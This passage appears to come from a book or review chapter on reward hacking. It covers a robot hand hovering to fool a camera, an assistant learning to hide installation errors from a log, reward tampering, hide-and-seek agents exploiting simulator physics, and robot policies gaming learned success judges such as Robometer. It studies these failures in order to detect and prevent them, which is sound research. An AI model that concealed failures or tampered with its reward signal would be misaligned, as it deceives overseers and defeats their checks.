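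In both of their examples, a person judges a software assistant from a log. In the first, the assistant can install a graphics package normally or with an option that hides error messages. If nothing about the package appears in the log, the person may think the assistant skipped the installation, when in fact it failed and the assistant hid the error. Training favours hiding errors unless the person is suspicious enough. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A person who is too sceptical gives the assistant little credit when no message appears, so training favours printing a long log that the person would rather not read. In simulations, the level of suspicion at which the assistant changed its behaviour matched the calculated thresholds exactly in the first example and with four exceptions in the second.

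An obvious response is to work out what the person believed and correct for it. Suppose the learner knows that the person judging the hand was 90 per cent sure of a grip. If *g* is the value of gripping and *h* the value of hovering, the person's choices establish that

0.9*g* + 0.1*h* = 1.8

The true values, *g* = 2 and *h* = 0, satisfy this equation. So do *g* = 0 and *h* = 18, which would describe someone who values hovering highly and grips not at all. That person would make the same choices as someone with the true values. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*, and show that unlimited comparisons cannot remove it. It is absent in some environments and large enough in others to permit very bad policies.

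Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to shrink it, and use the robot hand as an illustration. If people approved of the hand because they believed it had grasped the ball, the learner should credit their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré assume that people value a few features of what happens. If the only feature that matters is whether the hand grips the ball, hovering must be worth the same as staying far away. The value of hovering is then *h* = 0, and the value of grasping is *g* = 1.8 / 0.9 = 2.

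The front camera still shows the same picture for both states. The missing information comes from the assumption about what people care about, and the learner needs its own way to tell whether it is gripping the ball. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs about what they see together cover every combination of features that can occur. But their work is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people use. They suggest that large AI models might supply an approximate one.

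*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines the reverse problem, where the learner has the partial view. An assistant sees a user's words and clicks but not the user's goals or mood. A reward model that scores only the current observation cannot distinguish two users who type the same thing but want different things, even if both give perfectly accurate feedback.

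### Ratings before and after the outcome

Two studies from 2025 tested how far missing information changes people's judgements. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see all the products' features. One chatbot learned from ratings that a simulated shopper gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings the simulated shopper gave after buying a product and finding out whether it met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

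They then tested the two chatbots on 200 people. After the conversation and the decision, people gave both about the same rating out of 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
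| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for a product that did not meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. By this measure, the first chatbot left people slightly worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it wrongly told a customer that two products had 8K resolution.

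A language model simulated the outcomes used to train the second chatbot, so the training required no real purchases. Liang and colleagues argue that this can work even if the simulation contains errors, as long as the chatbot's sales talk cannot influence those errors. The simulated outcome acts as a second viewpoint, like the side camera. They also warn that a simple simulation may miss consequences that take many steps to appear.

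People also fill in what they can't see from what they expect of the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, which was safer if the car made mistakes. Beforehand, some people had watched the car drive well, some had watched it crash, and some had watched nothing. In an analysis of 138 people that used only answers given with extreme confidence, those who had seen a crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

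Still, people judged the same clips differently depending on something outside the clips. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative samples of the current policy's behaviour before asking for comparisons. They warn that samples that hid the policy's failures would also shift people's preferences, but in the wrong direction.

### Tampering with the reward

In the grasping case, the camera worked, people honestly reported what they thought they saw, and the system recorded their choices correctly. If the robot had rewritten the stored choices, that would have been *reward tampering*, the term *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward.

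An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, by changing the program that calculates the reward or the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario, for example, have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also tamper with the function's input, so that an intact program receives false information. A hypothetical self-driving car, for example, might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

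The hovering hand is a borderline case of input tampering. Everitt and colleagues would say that an agent tampers with its input if it puts a picture in front of the camera, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Their test is whether the agent has changed the relationship between the task and the observation beyond the range the designer intended. A designer who expected the hand to block the camera sometimes could therefore call hovering ordinary gaming. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) avoids this question by using a broader term, *observation interference*, for an action that leaves a person with a less informative view than another available action would have.

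A side camera would show that the hand is hovering rather than grasping the object, but it would not help against an agent that can also move that camera or edit its recordings. A measuring instrument can also become part of the system it measures without any agent trying to interfere with it, as Layzell's oscilloscope did.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by installing a more generous function, because it rates the resulting future by the current one. This protects the reward function from tampering but not its input, since the current function would still assign the maximum reward to a convincing false picture.

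### Goals about the ball or about the picture

The designers wanted the hand to hold a ball, but they rewarded it for a camera image that appeared to show this. Some AI safety researchers argue that better cameras cannot fully solve this problem, and that an agent's goals should concern the environment rather than its sense data. If the goal is a certain image, anything that produces the image achieves it. A simulated hand has only a few ways to do this, but a more capable agent could put a screen in front of the lens. A reward that worked in training could therefore fail as the agent became more capable. An agent whose goal concerned the ball itself would have no use for the screen, because it would know that the ball had not moved.

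Everitt and colleagues analyse a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard in which the agent's reward depends on its beliefs about the world instead of on its latest observation. The agent forms those beliefs to predict what it will observe. If it has to predict what happens when the robot hand lifts, it has reason to represent whether the hand is really gripping the ball. But if the reward function misinterprets the agent's beliefs, the agent can exploit the error. The agent's observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time, or it has no reason to form accurate beliefs.

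The main objection to environmental goals is that any training signal must depend on some observation. To reward a real grip, someone or something has to detect one. An agent that always grips the ball in training may have learned only to produce the rewarded reading, and may grip the ball because it cannot yet fake that reading. Adding a sensor to catch fakes only adds another reading, which a more capable agent might learn to control.

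The 2017 results on corrupted rewards partly support this objection. No agent can learn the true reward without some assumption about which observations are reliable. That assumption can be modest, though, because one safe place to check each state is enough, and the check does not have to happen at every step. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a robot that occasionally receives a careful human evaluation in the laboratory. The agent could learn from such an evaluation that hovering is worthless, even if the everyday camera still showed a grip. But the evaluation would have to cover hovering, which the people running the 2017 experiment had not anticipated.

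## Simulated hide-and-seek players that exploited the physics

The robot hand's reward was wrong because the people judging it saw only a picture. A simulator can avoid this problem by calculating the reward from the exact position of every object. But if the simulated physics has flaws, an agent can earn the reward in ways that would be impossible in the real world. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues found several such flaws when they trained agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

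### The arena and the score

Each game took place in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. The agents were spheres that moved when the simulator applied a force to them. They could grab the nearest object in front of them or lock an object in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

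Each agent received the positions and velocities of objects and other agents only if they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked the view. Thirty range sensors spaced evenly around its body measured the distance to whatever was nearby.

A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned any reward. After that the reward at each step was:

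| | Each hider | Each seeker |
|---|---|---|
| No seeker can see any hider | +1 | −1 |
| A seeker can see at least one hider | −1 | +1 |

An agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square received a reward of −10. Agents received no reward for moving boxes, using ramps or exploring. Apart from the boundary penalty, the reward depended only on the outcome.

### Five new strategies

At first the hiders simply ran away and the seekers chased them. Each later strategy was a response to the other team's last one:

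| Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders first lock every box they are not using | 458 million |

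These figures are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues. In a separate measurement of training speed, Baker and colleagues report 132 million games, or 34 hours, for the locked ramps.

Seekers could still climb the locked ramps. A seeker could drag a box to the edge of the arena, climb the ramp, step onto the box, ride it to the shelter and jump in. Baker and colleagues, who called this "box surfing", had expected the contest to end once the ramps were locked, because the boxes were too high to climb without one. Locking the boxes as well was only a partial defence. The hiders' average reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

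### Which strategies relied on a flaw

Building shelters, climbing ramps and locking objects would all make sense for robots in a real arena, but box surfing would not. A real robot drives forward by pushing backward against the floor. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, it can push only against the box, so the forward push on the robot and the backward push on the box cancel out. In the simulation, an agent could move without pushing against anything, whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it took the box along. The simulator calculated this correctly, and the flaw was in how the designers had defined movement.

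Other exploits seem to have relied on errors in the simulated physics. Thor Benson (2019) reports in the online magazine Inverse that agents got rid of ramps by pushing them through the arena's outer walls at particular angles. This served the hiders as well as locking the ramps. Seekers also learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward, according to a post by OpenAI that The Sociable reproduced. Both exploits probably resulted from how simulators handle contact. Simulators advance time in small steps, and an object can move partly inside another between steps. The simulator then has to push the two apart, and an inaccurate push can send an object through a wall or into the air.

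Some hiders ran out of the arena, shielding themselves with boxes. This required only open space beyond the play area, not impossible physics, and the boundary penalty removed the incentive to do it. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would discourage removing the ramps.

The researchers did not remove box surfing. Their paper presents it as one of six stages of increasingly complex strategy, but also lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. Both descriptions are reasonable. The researchers wanted to know whether competition would keep producing new strategies, so it hardly mattered to them if the boxes moved unrealistically, though it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to put the policy in a robot.

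A strategy that surprises researchers does not always rely on a flaw. In another version of the game, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. The researchers found this "completely surprising", but it did not violate the laws of physics.

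### Why the reward treats them alike

Suppose the hiders have locked both ramps and shut themselves in a shelter. A seeker that never sees a hider in the remaining 144 steps earns −144. A seeker that surfs to the shelter and keeps a hider in view from the 61st step earns −60 for the first 60 steps and +84 for the rest, a total of 24. If the hiders had left a ramp unlocked, a seeker that climbed it and kept a hider in view from the same step would also have earned 24.

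When both routes are open, the reward does not favour the realistic one. Once the hiders have locked the ramps, only the unrealistic route, surfing, earns a reward, so training strengthens it. The designer could penalise surfing only after learning that it was possible, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies the players used.

Varying the arena did not discourage box surfing either, because the same unrealistic force moved the agents in every arena. Baker and colleagues changed the layout, the number of agents and the shapes of the boxes from game to game. When they removed the walls, the agents never progressed beyond locking the ramps, and when they also reduced each team to one agent, the contest stopped at the second stage. The variety therefore helped the agents reach box surfing.

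### A perfect landing that would destroy the aircraft

Researchers often train robots in simulation because it is faster and cheaper than training real ones. The reward then depends on what happens in the simulation, although the researchers want the robot to succeed in the real world. Even an observer that measures the simulation perfectly cannot detect how the simulated outcome differs from the real one.

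*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised their users. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop an aircraft as it landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls their braking pressure. Feldt scored each candidate partly on how little force the aircraft and pilot experienced. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

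Feldt suspected the simulator and found that some of the forces were too large for the computer to store. Such a number rolls over, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. The software had evolved to brake so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which earned a perfect score.

Nick Cheney and colleagues saw something similar in soft robots made of simulated cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, adding energy that let the robots vibrate across the floor.

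### Patches, random variation and real trials

The most direct remedy is to correct the flaw. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping at the ground, required more cells and changed how they calculated the time step. Karl Sims, who evolved swimming creatures in the 1990s, had to correct a less obvious error. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. For a body part that swings like a weight on a spring, the method multiplies its energy at every step by

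1 + (ωΔ*t*)²

Here Δ*t* is the length of the step, and ω increases with how fast the part swings. If ωΔ*t* is 0.01, the part gains about 1 per cent in energy over 100 steps, which is easy to overlook. If it swings ten times as fast, its energy grows to 2.7 times the starting value over the same 100 steps. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the added energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. After Sims fixed this and another bug, they evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

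Patching does not always work. Lehman and colleagues also describe a project by William Punch and a group of physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

Randomly varying the simulation can make it harder for learners to exploit flaws that nobody has found yet. The designer changes the friction, masses or other physical properties from one trial to the next, so a policy that relies on one exact value does badly in the other trials. In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a policy for a robot hand called Dactyl entirely in simulation. The policy could turn a block in a real hand, but policies trained without the random physics did much worse there. Adding noise to the sensors and movements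 similarly disrupts tricks that need precision, such as hitting a ramp at exactly the right angle.

But the variation has to affect whatever the policy is exploiting. Agents would probably still surf if the weight of the boxes and the friction of the floor varied, because they could push themselves along without touching the ground. To discourage surfing, the designer would have to make the force depend on contact with the ground in at least some trials, and a designer who thought of that could correct the force in all of them.

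Testing on a real robot doesn't require anyone to guess the simulator's flaw. Antoine Cully and colleagues used simulation to evolve many different gaits for a six-legged robot. When the real robot was damaged, it tried some of these gaits, using the results to choose which to try next, and within two minutes it found one that worked. Training entirely on hardware would also avoid the simulator's errors, but Layzell's circuits show that a policy can then come to depend on conditions in the laboratory.

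Real trials, however, take time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, and a failed attempt may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

### Practising in generated video

Some researchers now replace the hand-built simulator with a *learned world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given action. The robot's policy chooses an action from the current image, the world model generates the next images, and the policy chooses again, so a whole attempt can take place without a robot moving. This is especially useful for soft objects and frequent contact, which are hard to program into a simulator.

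These world models tend to predict success too often, as Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLAW*. The models are trained mostly on recordings of people demonstrating tasks successfully, which include few examples of what happens when a robot fumbles. A model may therefore show a block staying in the gripper when a real one would have slipped out.

Suppose a careful grip holds a block in 60 per cent of real attempts and a careless grip in 20 per cent. A policy tries each grip 100 times, then learns by copying its successes. In real attempts, it copies 60 careful grips and 20 careless ones, so three-quarters of its examples are careful. If it trains in a world model where both grips succeed 90 per cent of the time, it copies 90 of each and learns no preference. If the model shows the careless grip succeeding more often than the careful one, training favours the careless grip.

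Feldt could trace his error to one calculation, but a learned world model has no single line of code to fix, so researchers have to correct it with data. Guo and colleagues ran their policy on a real robot arm, recorded its successes and failures, and trained the world model further on these recordings. They also included the original recordings so that the model would not overfit to the new ones. Then they generated many attempts, used another trained model to pick out the successful ones, and trained the policy on those and the real successes.

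The tasks included stacking blocks, opening a book and wiping marks off a whiteboard with a tissue. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and the generated attempts contributed an improvement of 11.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues measured both gains on the real robot, so a world model that overestimated success could not have inflated them.

Researchers also use generated video to test policies, and errors in the video can distort the results. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *outcome preservation* for the property that a generated attempt succeeds or fails as the real one would have. Without it, a policy can look better than it is. In VeoEval, one system the paper describes, a person watches each generated attempt and scores its success. This is harder than judging the robot hand, where a second camera could have shown that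 the hand was not touching the ball, because a generated attempt has no real ball to film. Someone has to run the policy on a robot to find out what would have happened.

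## Robot arms trained on the verdict of a vision model

A simulator can look up where every object is, but a real robot has only its sensors. When a gripper closes on a mug, the joint readings show that it has closed but not that it is holding the mug. A robot can also make every motion of washing a cup and leave it dirty, so cleanliness needs its own test, as Gao and colleagues point out. A person can judge each attempt, as the supervisor did for the robots that installed screws, but training can take thousands of attempts, so researchers have trained vision models to judge them instead.

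### Learning what success looks like

A *success classifier* is a learned reward model that outputs only success or failure. The simplest way to build one is to train a network to distinguish pictures of the finished task from pictures of other situations. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that it is not obvious which other situations to include, and that a learner can exploit a classifier just as it can exploit a handwritten reward.

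They compared two kinds of classifier in simulation. The first learned to separate examples of success from states that a randomly moving robot had reached, and then stayed fixed. The second, which they named VICE, kept learning while the robot trained, using states the current policy reached as examples of failure. If the policy reached a state that the classifier misclassified as a success, that state soon entered the training data as a failure.

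| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder to a goal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The numbers are average final distances from the goal. The four-legged robot started 3 metres away and hardly got closer with the fixed classifier. On the two harder tasks, VICE did better than the true signal, which gave 1 inside a goal region and 0 everywhere else. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's graded probabilities, which guide the robot much as a shaping term does.

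This method has an obvious snag, because a policy that has learned the task supplies real successes for the classifier to treat as failures. VICE deals with this by fixing the form of the classifier's output:

*D* = *p* / (*p* + π)

Here *p* is the learned estimate of how typical a state and action are of success, and π is the probability that the policy would take that action. When the policy's behaviour matches the examples, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two, so *D* settles at one half and *p* does not have to fall.

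HIL-SERL, a 2025 system in which a person corrects a real robot as it learns, uses a separate classifier for each task. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) followed its method for four assembly tasks, including pressing a memory module into a motherboard. An operator steered the robot by remote control and held down a button while the task was complete, to label those camera frames as successes. Each classifier learned from about 1,500 such frames and 3,000 others. The operator deliberately included near misses, such as a module that was only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. The classifiers did not change once the robot began training, so the operator had to anticipate what they might misclassify.

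### Where to set the threshold

The classifier's raw output *f* can be any number. Johannsmeier and Narang converted it to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ), and gave the robot a reward of 1 if the result was above 0.85 (an *f* above about 1.73) and 0 otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of binary reward for fast tasks such as balancing a ball. They note that either a written rule or a learned classifier can supply it. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, the average success rate rose from 42 to 97 per cent.

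A threshold of 0.85 passes fewer failures than 0.5 would, but it also misses more successes. This trade-off is reasonable because a missed success only denies the robot credit for one good attempt, while a passed failure rewards the robot for failing and may teach it to fail in the same way again.

Guo and colleagues measured both errors in a judge for their generated videos. The judge was a *vision-language model*, which takes in images or video along with text and outputs text. They asked it whether each of 40 attempts had succeeded and compared its answers with their own labels. It passed 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the attempts it passed were failures. They then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of failures accepted. Raising the threshold can also reject more real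 successes, and it cannot recover any that a lower threshold rejected.

A higher threshold works only when failures score lower than successes. If one kind of failure scores as high as successes, raising the threshold removes both.

### One judge for many tasks

Training a classifier for every task is laborious, so in *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built one model to score robot tasks in general. Given the instruction and a video of a whole attempt, it outputs a score from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. In their simulations, a model that had learned to score progress trained robots faster than one that had learned to score only success, although many robotics researchers prefer a plain 1 or 0.

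Their main difficulty was a shortage of failures, because most collections of robot videos record people demonstrating tasks correctly. They created failures from the successes by cutting videos short, so that the task was unfinished, and by pairing whole videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a complete failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of their model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

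The larger version, RoboReward-8B, was off by an average of 0.67 points on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. That was the smallest average error of 22 models, including much bigger general-purpose ones from 2025. Lee and colleagues then used it to train a real robot arm on two new tasks and tested each policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
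|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Training with the more accurate model also produced better robot performance. Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern in simulation, where a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated strongly (0.83) with the performance of the robots trained with it. They concluded that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a meaningful guide to its usefulness in training.

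*Robometer* (2026) presents another general judge, trained partly on comparisons between attempts. The judge estimates how far a task has progressed and how likely the robot is to have succeeded. The paper reports that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that performed the right action on the wrong object, and that training on those scores reinforced the mistake.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in Robometer and showed that it can go unnoticed because the robot is also getting better at its task. They worked mainly in simulation, where they could give a reward model only camera images and use the objects' positions to check what had really happened.

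In the main task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt was a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. Most attempts by the starting policy were neither successes nor wrong-object failures.

The robot used a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short series of movements. After the policy had learned from demonstrations, Luo and colleagues trained it further by reinforcement learning, using Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction to open the middle drawer.

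As a control, they trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm, but the reward was the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of 54 millimetres. They made five runs with each reward. Each run used 5,040 attempts, and they tested its final policy on 512 new ones. They also made three runs with RoboReward-8B and three with the recipe Robometer's developers published, which rewards predicted progress at each step and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

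| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. After training on Robometer, it succeeded in about 27 per cent and opened the wrong drawer in 25 per cent. Both rates rose in all five runs. With the completion signal, success rose at least as much, and the change in wrong-drawer failures was small enough to be chance. The two groups of runs differed only in their reward, so the Robometer reward caused the extra failures. An engineer who monitored only the success rate would have concluded that training on Robometer was working.

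The published recipe applies a threshold of 0.6 to Robometer's estimate. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed this threshold in 73 per cent of the successes and 89 per cent of the wrong-object failures. When Luo and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the recipe still tended to give wrong-object failures more reward than successes.

The policies were also moved from simulation to a real arm facing a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0 per cent for those trained on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the completion signal. With this many trials, the 14-point gap between the two rewards in wrong-drawer openings could plausibly be anything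 from 4 to 25 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

None of these policies was trained on the real arm, so the trials show that a habit learned in simulation carries over to hardware. They don't test whether training on Robometer's scores for real video would produce the same habit, but those scores suggest that it would. On videos of the starting policy's real trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes an average of 0.34.

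### How an accurate judge missed the error

Before training on a reward model, researchers usually check that it can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reward model gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets 0.5.

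The starting policy made 512 attempts, with 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer's AUROC for distinguishing successes from all failures was 0.850. It was 0.914 when the successes were compared only with the other failures, but 0.539, barely better than guessing, when they were compared only with the wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 per cent, so

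0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

The many attempts in which the robot achieved little were easy to recognise, and they largely determined Robometer's overall AUROC. That figure would have been about 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success.

Something close to this happened with a second starting policy, which already had some training on learned rewards. Across 20,992 attempts by that policy and its successors, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes, yet its overall AUROC was 0.813. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

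Luo and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the instruction while keeping the recordings the same. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores dropped almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. Robometer's scores therefore depended on the kind of action in the instruction but not on which drawer it named.

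RoboReward-8B made the same error, although Lee and colleagues had trained it on videos with altered instructions. Luo and colleagues suggest adding examples in which a robot performs the requested action on a different object in the same scene.

### Why success and failure rose together

In the main experiment, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. Training on these scores produced more successes and more wrong-object failures because both kinds of attempt scored well above the overall average of 0.32.

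Luo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the learner seeks high reward but pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting policy. Let *qᵢ* be the share of attempts that end in outcome *i* before training, *pᵢ* the share afterwards, and *rᵢ* the reward for that outcome. Training then chooses the new shares to maximise

sum of *pᵢrᵢ* − β × sum of *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

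The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the shares keep their starting values and grows as they move away from them. The number β, often called the *temperature*, sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

At the best choice of shares, the learner cannot gain by moving a tiny amount from one outcome to another. The benefit of adding a little more of outcome *i* is *rᵢ* − β ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every outcome. Solving for *pᵢ* gives

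*pᵢ* = *qᵢ* × exp(*rᵢ* / β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the new shares add up to 1. In words, training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by the exponential of its reward over the temperature, then rescales the results.

The drawer policy's starting shares, with invented scores and a temperature of 1, show the effect:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | New share |
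|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.8 | 2.226 | 38.3 | 24.9% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.8 | 2.226 | 31.4 | 20.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.221 | 83.9 | 54.6% |

Success and the wrong-object failure both become more common, and the other failures become less common. When training is gentle (a high temperature), an outcome makes up a larger share of attempts if its score is above the average for all attempts. Both outcomes score 0.8, and the average is 0.39.

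Stronger training does not fix this. At a temperature of 0.2, success rises to about 50 per cent and the wrong-object failure rises to about 41 per cent. The two always grow by the same factor because they have the same score.

If the wrong drawer scores a little higher than the right one, the result depends on how hard the learner optimises. With a score of 0.9 for the wrong drawer and a temperature of 1, both outcomes rise, to about 22 and 24 per cent. At a temperature of 0.05, wrong-object failures rise to 86 per cent and successes fall to 14 per cent, below where they started. Luo and colleagues saw the same reversal in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the learner could only choose among 24 fixed sets of random starting numbers for the diffusion policy. In one run on Robometer's scores, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

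The rule's predictions are approximate because it can only reweight things the policy already does, while real training also produces new behaviour. Luo and colleagues applied the rule to the 512 starting attempts, using the increase in reward that training had achieved. It predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs (the original five and three repeats).

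More direct evidence comes from comparing attempts that began from the same conditions before and after training. In the five runs from the second starting policy, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures, and only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures. The robot was mostly learning to open a drawer where it had previously opened none, rather than switching from the right drawer to the wrong one.

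### Predicting the failure before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before they trained anything. In their task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, half of which used the decoy, and it chose between the cubes largely by their position.

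A robot that chooses by position can stack more cubes from one position only by stacking fewer from the other. More wrong stacks therefore mean fewer correct ones, and training should favour whichever kind scores higher. When the decoy was almost the same red as the target, Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher, whichever cube the robot had used. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when the near-red decoy was always in that position.

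| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, decoy second, either near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, wrong stacks had scored an average of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. When the robot was trained on the simulator's record of success, it stopped building wrong stacks in that arrangement, so it was capable of learning the task.

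The third arrangement added an easy case, a blue decoy cube, and Robometer scored stacks of it very low. The policy had the same position preference for both decoys, so these low scores also turned it away from the second position when the decoy there was nearly red, which corrected its behaviour in that harder case.

In the second and third arrangements, training on Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 per cent. The target was always in the same position within each arrangement, so these figures do not establish that the robot had learned to look for the red cube. A robot that had learned only where to reach would have done just as well, as the parcel sorter did by relying on colour.

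Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before training. They collect attempts from the starting policy, label the outcomes, score each attempt with the reward model, and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine studies that trained the whole policy, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions in advance.

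These nine studies covered only two tasks. The check also requires someone to decide which failures to label separately. Here the researchers already knew that robots might act on the wrong object. A failure nobody had thought of would be counted under "other failures", and one that the starting policy never produced would not appear.

### Putting the other objects back

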